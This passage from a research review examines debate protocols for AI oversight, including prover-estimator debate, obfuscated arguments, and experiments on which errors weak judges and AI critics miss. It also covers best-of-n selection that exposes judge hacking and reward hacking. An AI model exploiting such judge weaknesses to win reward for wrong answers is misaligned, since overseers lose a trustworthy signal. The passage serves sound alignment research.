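A critic may be able to defeat a flawed proof of a false theorem by giving a counterexample, without finding the flaw. If the theorem is true, no counterexample exists, so the critic has to find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano point out that mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years. If the critic also misses the flaw, training rewards the proof as it would any other unexposed error.

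Software can have the same problem. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) describes a hypothetical programmer who puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, but even the programmer may not know where they are.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed a new form of debate in 2025 that does not require Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her argument into parts, and Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each part is to be true. Alice then has to show where he is wrong. Brown-Cohen and Irving set out the steps:

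1. Alice breaks her current claim into several subclaims.
2. Bob gives the probability that each subclaim is true. His probability for one subclaim can depend on whether the earlier ones are true.
3. Alice chooses a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. The chosen subclaim becomes the current claim, and the process repeats until the claim is simple enough for the judge to decide directly.

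In each round, Alice splits a claim, and the judge also checks whether Bob's new probabilities fit the one he gave that claim earlier. Alice gains if they are off in the direction she predicted and loses if they are off in the other. In the last round, the judge compares Bob's probability with the truth. The stakes grow by a fixed factor each round, and Bob loses whatever Alice gains.

To see how this deals with obfuscation, suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime. She divides the possible values of its smaller factor into 1,000 ranges, each equally likely to contain it, and claims that each range is empty. Exactly one of these claims is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each claim a probability of 99.9%. He adds that if the first 999 ranges are empty, the last one certainly contains the factor, so his probabilities are consistent with his belief that RSA-2048 is not prime.

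Alice picks a range and says that 99.9% is too low. In the scoring rule of Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, the corrected version of the original paper, her reward is then proportional to the truth (1 or 0) minus Bob's probability. If the judge could check the range directly, she would usually gain 0.001 but would lose 0.999 one time in a thousand. On average she gets

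0.999 × 0.001 − 0.001 × 0.999 = 0.

Alice gains nothing from a flaw that she can't locate herself. If she could locate it, a Bob with the same abilities could too, and he would lower his probability for that range.

The main theorem generalises this example. If Alice is honest, can answer every subclaim correctly and has a "stable" way of splitting the problem, she can secure a minimum reward whatever Bob does. If she is dishonest, Bob has a strategy that keeps her average reward close to zero, even if her argument is obfuscated, and that uses not much more computation than she does. If stable arguments exist for nearly all the questions, Alice therefore does best by answering nearly all of them correctly, as long as Bob responds well to her strategy.

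### What stability rules out

Now suppose Alice is honest and her claim is true, but it depends on 1,000 lemmas that must all hold. A dishonest Bob says the claim is false but gives each lemma a 99.9% probability. Alice correctly objects that one of these probabilities is too low, and earns 0.001. Bob is barely penalized for denying a true claim, because he divided his error among 1,000 probabilities. The stability assumption excludes such arguments by requiring that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims have only a small effect on the conclusion.

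*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) tied stability to fractional block sensitivity (ρ), an existing measure from computer science. If Alice's claim is false and Bob picks one of her subclaims at random, using the best possible weights, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking one she answered wrongly.

Suppose a claim counts as true if most published papers on the subject support it, and Alice says that two-thirds do. If the claim is false, she has wrongly counted at least a sixth of all the papers (2/3 − 1/2) as supporting it. That is a quarter of the papers she says support it, so Bob has a 1/4 chance of picking one she is wrong about, and ρ = 4. If she says that only 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single mistake is enough to overturn it, and ρ = 50. A proof with n steps that must all be correct has ρ = n.

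Li and colleagues use this in a new protocol. Bob wins immediately if he shows that Alice's way of splitting a claim has a ρ above an agreed limit. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities set by the weights. After d rounds, he catches a false claim with probability at least ρ^(−d). With ρ = 4 and five rounds, that is 1 in 1,024, so about 4,700 repeated debates would catch it with 99% probability. If every claim has 99 subclaims, checking everything would mean checking about 9.5 billion final claims.

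This guarantee holds for each question, whereas the 2025 protocol guarantees good results only on average over many questions. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy, whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it learns about human judgement only by asking the judge questions. For a long proof, which one bad step can invalidate, the judge and an honest Bob would therefore have to check nearly everything.

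The original theorem mistakenly defined stability using the probability of each subclaim given the earlier ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected this in July 2026 by using each subclaim's overall probability. The new proof constructs Bob's strategy using a procedure that nobody can run in practice, because it requires the right answers. The proof therefore shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but training still has to find it.

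### Does this solve the problem?

In a comment on the 2025 post, Barnes praised the technical work but called the paper's title a bit misleading. Barnes did not think the result should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. A judge could already have stayed safe by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated. The hard part was to avoid also rejecting honest arguments that look the same, and Barnes thinks the new protocol does not solve the examples from 2020. Irving agreed with the comment. Jacob Pfau, another researcher in the discussion, suggested that the result should significantly change the views of most people who knew of the problem, if they hadn't realised that only honest arguments were at stake.

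People disagree partly because they started with different beliefs. A protocol that reliably denies reward to obfuscated arguments is better than one they can fool, but its usefulness depends on how many important truths have stable arguments, which nobody has measured. Barnes allowed that the honest debaters in the physics experiments may have used poor tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. But Barnes also cites Christiano's example of a model that learns to translate a language without seeing translations. It may translate well and still have no argument for its choices that a person could check.

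In *When Debate Fails* (2026), a paper for an AAAI symposium, Guan and Hou tested whether models can learn to play the game at all. They trained small language models on questions about passages of several thousand words, starting both the prover and the estimator from a Llama model with one billion parameters. Stronger models acted as the judge, marking claims as true or false. They trained the estimator to match those marks. They used reinforcement learning to reward the prover for finding subclaims where the estimator was wrong and for splitting claims in ways that led to correct answers.

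The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% with no clear upward trend, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. Models with three and eight billion parameters did not learn reliably either. In a sample debate, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator's probabilities stayed near 50% even though it could read the passage.

Guan and Hou conclude that the incentives in the theory are not automatically learnable by models, and they call the failure structural rather than a result of scale, but their evidence doesn't establish this. The prover's KL divergence from its starting point stayed almost flat, so the prover had barely changed, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that agents learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses. They also list small models and shallow debates among the likely causes, and they did not measure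 obfuscation. The experiment is better evidence that these models couldn't play the game than that the game rewards the wrong behaviour.

### Would removing obfuscated arguments remove unexposed errors?

The invented critic described earlier succeeded 90% of the time at each of three stages, so it exposed about 73% of errors. If obfuscation were the only reason it failed at the first stage, finding the error, a protocol that stopped obfuscated arguments completely would raise its success rate at that stage to 100%. The critic would then expose 81% of errors, and the other 19% of wrong answers would still earn full reward.

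The theorems don't address those failures because they assume the judge decides the simplest claims correctly. In the discussion of the 2025 post, Irving called consistent human bias a big issue that can make the result unsafe before the debate protocol even matters. If the judge always believes a certain kind of false claim, the policy can lead the debate to a claim of that kind and be rewarded without obfuscating anything.

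The theorems about prover-estimator debate also assume that Alice and Bob have access to the same knowledge. Using one model for both roles, as in the 2018 proposal, helps satisfy this assumption but makes shared mistakes more likely. Bob knows that the conclusion of an obfuscated argument is wrong and can give it a low probability from the start, but he may not suspect an unexposed error at all. If both debaters confuse standard errors with standard deviations, Bob will confidently accept the result of the caffeine trial, Alice will see no reason to challenge his estimate, and the debate will never reach the table that contains the mistake. A version of Bob that would catch the mistake may exist in theory, but this debate would not train Bob to catch it.

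Stability could even increase the reward for some errors that critics cannot expose. A correct answer that depends on a long chain of reasoning earns little under these protocols, while a wrong answer does well if it seems to have plenty of independent support. Suppose fifty papers back a false claim using the same faulty dataset. The argument looks stable because it would survive if several of the papers were wrong, but the mistake in the dataset undermines them all. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that asking the judge more questions cannot establish whether pieces of evidence are independent. Unless the critic knows where the data came from, the policy can earn more by citing the fifty papers than by giving the correct but fragile argument.

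## Which errors do AI critics fail to expose?

The theorems about debate assume a critic that plays well, but actual critics miss many errors, even in answers from models never trained against them. Experiments on these critics show which wrong answers could earn reward when training begins.

### Knowing that an answer is wrong and saying why

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to summarise one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story, and to criticise such summaries. The models learned by imitating human examples, without reinforcement learning. To test the critic, the researchers had people write misleading summaries, each with a hard-to-spot flaw, and asked a second group to look for flaws. The second group found the planted flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time when they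 could read eight of the model's critiques. Even with this help, they missed most of the planted flaws, in a task that takes a person about ten minutes at most.

A critic may miss a flaw altogether, or it may sense that an answer is bad and fail to say why. Saunders and colleagues separated these cases by comparing three abilities of the same model:

1. Generation is the average quality of the answers it writes.
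2. Discrimination is the quality of the answers it picks when it writes two and keeps the one it rates as less likely to be flawed.
3. Critique is the quality of the answers that remain when it writes two and criticises both, and a person keeps the one with the less serious valid criticism.

When a model discriminates better than it critiques, its ratings reflect flaws that its critiques leave out. This happened with summaries and with logic puzzles that ask for true-or-false values satisfying a formula. The reverse happened with addition and reading comprehension questions. For summaries, the gap was about as large in the strongest models as in the weakest. Part of this gap may be impossible to close. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model could recognise the writing style of someone whose summaries often have flaws, which would help it rate a summary but not point to a specific flaw.

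Larger models also wrote answers that were harder to criticise. People found no flaw in fewer than 15% of the answers from the weakest models, but in more than 30% of those from the strongest. This is partly because the stronger models' answers were better. But even among answers with a flaw that people found, the same critic was less likely to write a helpful critique if a stronger model had written the answer. Critics improved with size faster than answers became harder to criticise, so larger models were still better at criticising their own answers. Saunders and colleagues had no strong reason to think this trend was fundamental, and they did not know whether it would hold after reinforcement learning on both answers and critiques.

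Their measurements of summaries relied on people to decide whether a summary had flaws, and people miss flaws too. Later studies used problems with known answers and found a similar pattern in much stronger models. *Variation in Verification* (2025) had 15 models check answers written by 15 models. Nearly every checker caught fewer errors when a stronger model had written the answer, partly because weak models often contradict themselves, which is easy to notice. *Hard2Verify* (2025) compared GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on difficult open-ended mathematics. All three most easily spotted the errors of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of them. When Claude Sonnet 4 did the checking, it labelled the great majority of steps as correct and could not identify the errors of the two stronger models. A weak judge without a critic has much the same difficulty finding a stronger model's errors.

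### A debate between two copies of a stronger model

Elasky and colleagues tested in May 2026 whether a critic can help such a judge. In their protocol, the stronger model plays both the proposer, which is the policy in this setting, and the critic:

1. The proposer writes an answer.
2. The critic reads the answer, reasons about it, and declares whether it agrees or disagrees.
3. Both write two rounds of arguments. In each round they write at the same time, so neither can see what the other is writing.
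4. A weaker model, the judge, reads everything and decides whether the answer is correct.

Unlike Kenton and colleagues, the researchers instruct the critic to agree with correct answers, which makes the protocol more like a second opinion than the 2018 adversarial game.

The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which the proposer argues for its answer and no critic replies, and with direct judging, in which the judge sees only the answer. They used 976 programming problems from CodeContests+, where a program must pass hidden tests, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow an unstated rule, and the solver must apply the rule to a new grid. An answer is correct only if every cell is right.

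They scored the judge by macro-F1. For the answers that are actually correct, let h be the number that the judge labels correct and m the number it misses, and let f be the number of wrong answers that it labels correct. The F1 score for correct answers is

F1 = 2h / (2h + f + m).

The F1 score for incorrect answers is calculated the same way, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. A judge that marks every answer correct gets a low macro-F1. If 75 of 100 answers are correct, such a judge is right 75% of the time, but its F1 scores are 0.86 for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.43.

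Debate produced a higher macro-F1 than consultancy in three of the five model pairs. The last two columns of the table are estimates based on the counts Elasky and colleagues report for each type of mistake.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 (points) | Wrong answers the critic endorsed | Wrong answers the judge accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 27% | 33% |
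| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 22% | 22% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 51% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 53% | 42% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 37% | 43% |

The puzzle results are imprecise because there were few puzzles. For the Opus pair, the 95% confidence interval for the gain is 6 to 26 points. The changes in the last two rows could easily be zero, but the experiment could have missed a gain of up to about three to five points.

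### How many wrong answers did the judge still accept?

In the three pairs where debate helped, the share of answers wrongly accepted was 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points lower than with consultancy. These are shares of all answers, so they don't directly show what fraction of the wrong answers judges accepted. The Opus judge wrongly accepted 18.5% of all answers after debate. Since about 39.5% of the answers were wrong, it accepted 18.5/39.5, or 47%, of the wrong ones. The same calculation gives 22% for the Gemini pair and 33% for the larger Qwen pair. After consultancy, the three judges had accepted roughly 50 to 70% of wrong answers. Debate therefore led judges to accept far fewer wrong answers, but between a fifth and a half of them still received full reward.

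Consultancy is also an easy baseline to beat, because hearing only the proposer's side makes a judge more inclined to agree. Compared with direct judging, debate reduced wrong acceptances from 13.3% to 8.3% of all answers in the Gemini pair and from 17.0% to 8.7% in the larger Qwen pair. In the Opus pair, debate raised wrong acceptances from 16.0% to 18.5%. The Opus judge had been too strict on its own, and debate reduced its wrong rejections from 21.0% of all answers to 0.8%, so it still made far fewer mistakes in total. Wrong acceptances also rose slightly in the two pairs where debate did not help.

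Whether the Opus judge became a better source of reward depends on how much harm each type of mistake does in training. Suppose a policy writes four right and four wrong answers to a problem, and the training algorithm pushes each one up or down by its reward minus the average reward of the eight. With perfect labels, each right answer gets +0.5 and each wrong one −0.5. If the judge wrongly rejects one right answer, the other three get +0.625 and all four wrong answers still get −0.375. If it wrongly accepts one wrong answer, that answer gets +0.375, the same as each right answer. An occasional wrong rejection therefore slows learning without reinforcing any error, whereas a wrong acceptance trains the policy to repeat the error. Enough wrong rejections can still do serious damage, especially if the judge always rejects the same kind of correct answer.

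### When does a critic help the judge?

Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for debate to help. The first is that the critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. It isn't enough for the critic to be better at checking answers than at writing them. The five debaters solved 60 to 74% of the problems themselves and classified 76 to 91% of answers correctly, but debate still had no effect in two pairs because the critic's classifications were about as accurate as the judge's.

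In the three successful pairs, the judge's macro-F1 after hearing the critic came within three points of the critic's own. The judge had in effect adopted the critic's ability to classify answers, and it missed many of the same errors. Replacing the Qwen3.5-35B judge with Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the debaters, raised macro-F1 from 0.66 to 0.80 for direct judging but only from 0.83 to 0.84 for debate. Once a judge is good enough to follow the critic, a better judge exposes few extra errors with the same critic.

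With the stronger judge, debate's lead over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. Giving the original judge simpler instructions cut the lead to 7.3 points, because the longer instructions had made it perform badly without a critic. Elasky and colleagues treat the smaller figure as more reliable.

The second condition is that the judge must treat the critic's objection as a claim to check. A Claude Opus model read samples of the judges' correct verdicts and marked whether each judge had done any checking of its own. In the successful pairs, judges checked in at least 91% of debates. The gpt-oss judge checked in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates, and the smallest Qwen judge in 67% of consultancies and 53% of debates. When a critic was present, these two judges tended to summarise what each side had said, as if weighing testimony.

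In one programming problem, the judge caught an error by checking the critic's claim on a small case. The problem asks for a tree of n points in which the sizes of all the subtrees add up to s. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, but the proposer's program rejected only totals smaller than n. Judging alone, the Qwen judge ran the examples from the problem statement, added a trivial case, and accepted the program. In the debate, the critic raised the correct lower bound. The judge worked out the bound again, tried n = 3 and s = 3, found that the smallest possible total was 5, and rejected the program. The critic had nearly missed the error. It had tested n = 2 and s = 2, which is also impossible, and marked the program's answer of "Yes" as correct.

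People may meet the second condition more easily than weak models do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) recorded judges' beliefs before and after each debate, to separate the effect of the debate from what the judges already knew. People corrected their mistakes, but weaker models did not. Judges who were less confident at the start benefited more.

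The benefit came almost entirely from the critic's first message. In the three successful pairs, removing the later arguments left 94 to 99% of verdicts unchanged. Extra argument on the proposer's side did not substitute for a critic. On the programming problems, the larger Qwen judge did no better with two independent consultants than with one, and the smaller Qwen judge did worse. These results do not show what later rounds might contribute during training, when debaters could learn to use them.

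Five pairs are too few to establish the two conditions as a general rule. Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so the experiment can't show whether either failure alone would have been enough. Those two pairs also contained the weaker models, which may have struggled for other reasons. Claude Opus labelled the judges' behaviour and no person checked its labels, although a drop from 82% to 31% is hard to explain by labelling errors alone.

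### When the answer key is wrong

In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported almost the opposite result. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, and showing the judge only the answers worked at least as well as either. When both debaters were wrong, judges tended to endorse whichever arguments sounded plausible, and debate made this worse. On the programming benchmark BigCodeBench, the judge appeared to accept 90% of wrong answers after debate, compared with 30% when it saw only the answers.

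Elasky and colleagues report that Elasky and Nakasako traced the increase on that benchmark mainly to flaws in its questions and tests. One task was to produce a series of dates that included both the first and last day. For 1 to 10 January, that makes ten dates, but the hidden test required nine. Both debaters produced ten and the judge agreed with them, so their answer was recorded as an error that the debate had failed to expose. An automated review found problems of some kind in 646 of the 1,140 tasks. The researchers therefore moved to tasks with more reliable answers, because a faulty answer key distorts estimates of how many errors escape a debate.

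### What kinds of error escape?

Misreadings of the question are among the hardest errors for critics to notice. In a pilot debate on an olympiad problem about 25 students and some candies, the proposer read one phrase as allowing the students to be divided into groups in any way. It took the worst case, added the numbers from 0 to 24, and answered 300. The official answer is different, but the critic accepted the proposer's reading, checked only what followed from it, and confirmed that the derivation and arithmetic were correct. Elasky and colleagues found the same pattern in 85 to 100% of the cases they reviewed in which a critic endorsed a wrong answer. *DeepCritic* (2025) describes a similar problem in models that review solutions one step at a time, whose comments are often brief and superficial and repeat the original reasoning instead of examining it.

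A critic may also let an unproved step pass because the conclusion looks right. In another pilot debate, the proposer had to find the largest possible value of a ratio over a family of sequences. It asserted without proof that the best sequence falls by the same amount at each step, and got the correct number. The critic accepted the assertion on similarly loose grounds and moved on to checking the arithmetic. Grading against an answer key would count this as a success, but someone who asked for a proof would have received a defective one. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) reports that models reached correct answers through nonsensical steps even on olympiad problems from the last few months, whose answers they were less likely to have memorised.

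Critics miss some errors because they share the weakness that produced them. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models answered questions about medical images and then judged wrong answers from all six, without knowing which model had written each one. After adjusting for how lenient each model was in general and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were 2.32 to 8.53 times higher when the answer was its own. For a model that accepts 30% of other models' errors, this would mean accepting 50% to 79% of comparable errors of its own. The critic in a debate is often a copy of the policy, so it may be least reliable on the errors it has to find. However, the models in this study only had to accept or reject an answer, and a critic told to attack the answer might examine it more closely.

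Critics can detect other errors but cannot turn them into useful objections. *Critique-RL* (2025) trained critics in two stages, first to detect wrong answers and then to give feedback that helps correct them. In one example, a critic recognised that a solution was wrong after the first stage, but gave a constructive suggestion only after the second. A judge who can't find the flaw alone needs more than a verdict from the critic. In a later experiment with stronger selection, one coding answer contained a bug that no sampled critic could demonstrate. Saunders and colleagues warned in 2022 that critiques do not help with flaws that a model cannot put into words, and thought this might be a core difficulty of alignment.

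Finally, a critic can point to the exact flaw and still lose. In one debate between the gpt-oss models, the proposer's program printed 4 for n = 0, where the correct answer was 1. The critic named this case in its last message but wrongly said that the program printed 0. The judge included n = 0 in a table of checks and wrote that the program handled it with a special rule and printed 1, but the program had no such rule. The judge rejected the critic's objection as incorrect and accepted the answer with 99% confidence.

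## What happens to accuracy as a policy is optimised harder against a debate?

Most of the critics described so far assessed answers from models that had not been optimised against them. In the invented example of a policy trained under increasing pressure, accuracy eventually fell. Two experiments in 2026 varied the pressure step by step to see what happens in actual debates. One used language models on programs, puzzles and proofs, and the other used a simple game with images.

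### Selecting from a tree of answers

Arcadia Alignment wanted to compare forms of debate without paying for a training run each time. The researchers left Claude Sonnet 4.6's weights unchanged, had it write 50 answers to each question, and calculated which answers a debate would favour. The model also wrote 50 critiques of each answer and 20 rebuttals to each critique, which made about 52,500 pieces of text per question, at a cost of around $500. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B in the main experiments, judged whether each answer was correct by replying "yes" or "no". The score was the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

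With all the scores in hand, the researchers could apply any amount of best-of-n selection by arithmetic. Rank the 50 answers from 1 (lowest score) to 50 (highest), draw n of them at random with replacement, and keep the best. The chance of ending up with the answer ranked k is

(k/50)^n − ((k − 1)/50)^n.

The first term is the chance that no draw ranks above k, and the second is the chance that every draw ranks below k. With n = 1, each answer has a 2% chance of being selected. The top answer's chance rises to 18% with n = 10 and 33% with n = 20.

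The critic selects in the same way but in reverse, keeping the critique that leaves the answer with the lowest score. Suppose an answer has only four possible critiques, which leave it with scores of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.1. An unoptimised critic picks one at random, so the answer's average score is 0.55. A best-of-2 critic picks the most damaging critique 7 times in 16, which lowers the average to 0.41. A rival answer that scores 0.5 after every critique would therefore rank below this answer with the unoptimised critic and above it with the best-of-2 critic.

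The policy then uses these values to choose among its answers. With rebuttals, the calculation starts one level deeper, with the policy's best reply to each critique. The researchers can therefore make either side stronger while holding the other fixed. They measure how often the policy's chosen answer is correct. This can improve even if the judge's verdicts remain poor, as long as the judge's scores favour correct answers on average.

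### Programs, puzzles and proofs

The main experiment used 28 questions from three benchmarks, each with a reliable way to check answers. LiveCodeBench contains programming contest problems, and ARC-AGI-1 is an earlier set of the coloured-grid puzzles that Elasky and colleagues used. In miniF2F, the model must prove mathematical statements in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The researchers chose questions that Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in more than 5% but no more than 60% of its attempts, which left room for selection to improve accuracy.

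| Task | Selecting against the judge alone | Adding a critic | Adding a rebuttal |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | Win rate rose, accuracy fell | Win rate fell, accuracy rose | Accuracy rose further |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Accuracy rose by about 20 points | Accuracy rose | Accuracy rose further |
| miniF2F | Signs of judge hacking | Win rate fell, accuracy rose | Win rate rose, accuracy fell |

On the programming problems, ten samples were enough for the judge to prefer worse programs. Gao and colleagues measured the same divergence with reward models. In this case, an ordinary critic removed it, with no selection among its critiques. But on the puzzles, the weak judge's preferences were good enough for selection to improve accuracy without any critic.

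The rebuttal on miniF2F is the clearest case of more debate making things worse. Arcadia Alignment does not explain it, but the policy's instructions may explain why. Under them, the policy must not concede, and if the critic claims that a lemma doesn't exist, the policy must state the lemma's name and exact form. The judge cannot run Lean or search its library, so a confident defence of a broken proof may look just like a defence of a sound one.

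Debate also adds text, which might help by itself. In a test of this, the policy got as much extra room to think as the longest critique and rebuttal took up. Debate still did better than extra thinking on the programs and puzzles, but worse on the Lean proofs.

The broad pattern held with GPT-5.4-mini and GLM-5.2 as debaters and with two other judges. It also held on 30 questions randomly chosen from those that Sonnet 4.6 got right sometimes but not always. However, the main programming result comes from only ten problems, and in some tests accuracy with a critic present began to fall at the strongest selection. The researchers think this may be a sign of reward hacking and expect that more optimisation pressure might make it obvious.

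### Did a stronger critic help?

Arcadia Alignment found that selecting the best of ten critiques, rather than using an average one, made almost no difference to the policy's accuracy, although in theory stronger critiques should force the policy to give better answers. The change was smaller than the margin of error on all three benchmarks. On the programming problems, the effect without rebuttals was noisy or slightly negative. With rebuttals, it looked positive when the policy was also under strong selection, but the confidence interval included zero.

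The experiment could easily have missed a small benefit. Weak selection hardly changes the critic. Strong selection makes the result noisy because it depends on only a handful of critiques per answer. If the policy has few wrong answers left to avoid, even a perfect critic can't help much. The researchers suggest that a stronger critic may start to matter only when the policy has learned to beat the ordinary one, which may not have happened on their questions.

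The effect of a stronger critic also varied widely between problems, which the average doesn't show. A stronger critic improved accuracy on five of the ten programming problems, because the best critiques gave a specific input on which the program failed, but it reduced accuracy on another. Arcadia Alignment published one example of each.

### A wrong formula and a counterexample

The first problem describes a tree with N arms, each M points long, that meet at a centre. A walker starts at the centre and moves to a random neighbouring point at each step. How many steps will it take, on average, to visit every point?

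The policy's program printed NM(NM + N − 1). Its comments show that it had guessed the formula and checked it against the one sample in the problem, N = 2 and M = 2, for which both the formula and the correct answer give 20. The official solution, evima's *Random Walk on Tree*, derives the true formula:

M² × [2 × (N/1 + N/2 + … + N/N) − 1].

The two formulas agree whenever N = 1, so a critic who tests only single-armed trees will never find the mistake. They differ at N = 2 and M = 1, where the program prints 6 instead of the correct answer, 5.

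In a weak critique, the critic tried this input, miscalculated the correct answer as 6, and concluded that the program was right by accident. The critic then suggested N = 3 and M = 2, where the program prints 48, and asserted that the true answer "almost certainly differs". The true answer is 40, but the critic never worked it out. The judge gave the program a score of 0.59.

A strong critique also tried N = 2 and M = 1, calculated the correct answer as 4, and said the program's answer of 6 was wrong. The judge's score fell to 0.0. Selection among critiques worked here, because a policy facing this critic would gain nothing from the guessed formula.

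But the critique's answer of 4 is wrong too, because a correct program prints 5 for this input. The critique won because it gave a definite number that contradicted the program, and a judge that answers in one word could not check which number was right. The judge might well have rejected a correct program too, since 5 also contradicts the critique.

### A real bug that no critique could demonstrate

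The second problem involves a factory with two kinds of machine for each process. Machine S handles A products and costs P yen, while machine T handles B products and costs Q yen. Part of the task is to find the cheapest mix that can handle at least W products.

The policy's program used ternary search to find the best number of T machines. Ternary search compares the cost at two points inside a range, discards the part of the range beyond the more expensive point, and repeats. It finds the minimum if the cost falls steadily to a single low point and then rises. Here the factory has to buy whole machines, so the cost can rise and fall more than once.

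The program fails on a small example in which S handles 3 products for 4 yen, T handles 2 products for 3 yen, and the factory needs to handle 6.

| T machines | S machines needed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 8 |
| 1 | 2 | 11 |
| 2 | 1 | 10 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 |

The program compares the costs for one and two T machines, which are 11 and 10 yen. It then rules out every option below one machine, including zero, which was the cheapest choice. Its answer is 9 yen instead of 8. For a factory with this single process and a budget of 8 yen, it would report a capacity of 5 products when 6 are possible.

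The official solution avoids the problem by trying every number of machines up to a limit. In *Sensor Optimization Dilemma 2*, en_translator explains that B machines of type S do the same work as A machines of type T, so one can always replace the more expensive set with the cheaper one. An optimal mix therefore never needs more than B machines of type S together with more than A of type T.

Even the strongest critique that Arcadia Alignment sampled did not include a failing input. It correctly explains that rounding up creates steps in the cost, so ternary search can discard the minimum. It then works through two sets of numbers, finds that the program handles both, and concludes that a case with more steps could go wrong. In its first example, the costs for zero, one and two T machines are 9, 10 and 8, a rise followed by a fall that would have supported its argument, but it miscalculates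 the middle cost as 7 and misses this.

Unlike the flaw in an obfuscated argument, this bug is easy to find with a script, which would have to check only the 7,776 combinations of the five numbers from 1 to 6, including the one above. The critic had diagnosed the error but could not demonstrate it, partly because the researchers had turned off its private reasoning to save money.

The judge still faces the same dilemma as with an obfuscated argument, because the critic is instructed not to concede and will make equally unproven allegations against correct programs. Selecting the most damaging critiques only favours the unproven allegation that sounds worst, which may be why a stronger critic lowered accuracy on this problem.

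If the ternary-search program gets the highest score of the 50 in these debates, best-of-10 raises its chance of selection from 2% to 18%, and best-of-20 raises it to 33%. After reinforcement learning, the policy could also start using ternary search on other problems where the cost changes in steps, and those programs would work on most inputs.

### Averaging many ordinary critiques

The null result is less puzzling given the baseline the stronger critic had to beat. In this design, an answer's value against an unoptimised critic is its average score over all 50 critiques, which is a much steadier measure than the score from the single critique it might receive in training.

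More critiques can help by averaging out chance differences between them, or by giving the critic more chances to find an especially damaging one. In a follow-up comment, one of the researchers compared these two effects using the same number of critiques for each. Averaging had a large effect. Choosing the most damaging critique added little, except on the programming problems with rebuttals.

Averaging scores over many critiques makes a wrong answer less likely to beat a correct one. In an invented example, a correct answer scores 0.7 on average after a critique and a wrong one 0.5, and single scores follow a bell curve around these averages with a standard deviation of 0.3. If each answer gets one critique, the wrong answer scores higher about 32% of the time. If each gets 50 critiques and the scores are averaged, this happens less than 0.1% of the time.

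Averaging over more critiques doesn't correct an error that critics consistently fail to expose. If the wrong answer's average is 0.75 instead of 0.5, it beats the correct one 55% of the time with one critique each and 80% of the time with 50, because the extra critiques remove the luck that sometimes let the correct answer win. Exposing such an error takes a better critique, and on the factory problem none of the 50 was good enough.

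When true counterexamples are rare, a single strong critique can be more useful than the average over many. Suppose one critique in ten lowers the random-walk program's score to 0 and the others leave it at 0.59. The average score is 0.53, which barely penalises the program. A critic that picks the best of ten critiques has a 65% chance of including the damaging one, which lowers the expected score to about 0.21. But the same selection will also find the one false accusation in ten that the judge believes about a correct program.

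Repeated sampling also helps critics outside debate. In *Verify Less, Evolve More* (2026), a critic predicted which machine-learning ideas would work. Pooling more of its votes improved the predictions considerably at first, but only a little beyond 16 votes.

### How much pressure is best-of-10?

Best-of-n moves a policy towards high scores efficiently, so even ten draws can matter when compared with thousands of training steps. The KL divergence it produces is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.4 for n = 10. In the earlier invented example, accuracy had fallen to 50% by a divergence of about 1.1. Arcadia Alignment points out that selection often raised the policy's win rate by more than 20 percentage points, far more than a single training update would.

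The researchers expect the shape of their curves to carry over to training better than the exact numbers. Gao and colleagues found a similar relationship between the reward model's score and the gold score under best-of-N and reinforcement learning, although reinforcement learning needed a larger KL divergence to reach the same point. The scaling law of Aouad and colleagues also held for best-of-N and for adjusting the policy's probabilities directly. But neither experiment had a critic, and Arcadia Alignment warns that the comparison is less straightforward with two players.

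A more serious gap is that best-of-n can miss rare errors. It can make an answer at most n times as likely as before, because it can only select from answers the policy has drawn. An error that appears once in 10,000 answers can reach at most one in 1,000 under best-of-10, and a pool of 50 answers will probably not contain it. Reinforcement learning can multiply the error's frequency again with every update, if it ever samples the error.

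Selection also treats every question separately, so success on one question has no effect on the next. A policy in training, however, would have 28 chances to learn a phrase that fools the judge on all 28 questions. Only full training, such as the runs by Kenton and colleagues, can test whether a policy learns such a trick.

The results with a critic hardly changed when the researchers let the Qwen judge reason about the programming problems, rather than answer in one word, and took eight verdicts per exchange. Selection against the judge alone became more accurate, but the critic's arguments, which a stronger model wrote, still helped more than the judge's own reasoning.

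### Turning up the pressure with quantilizers

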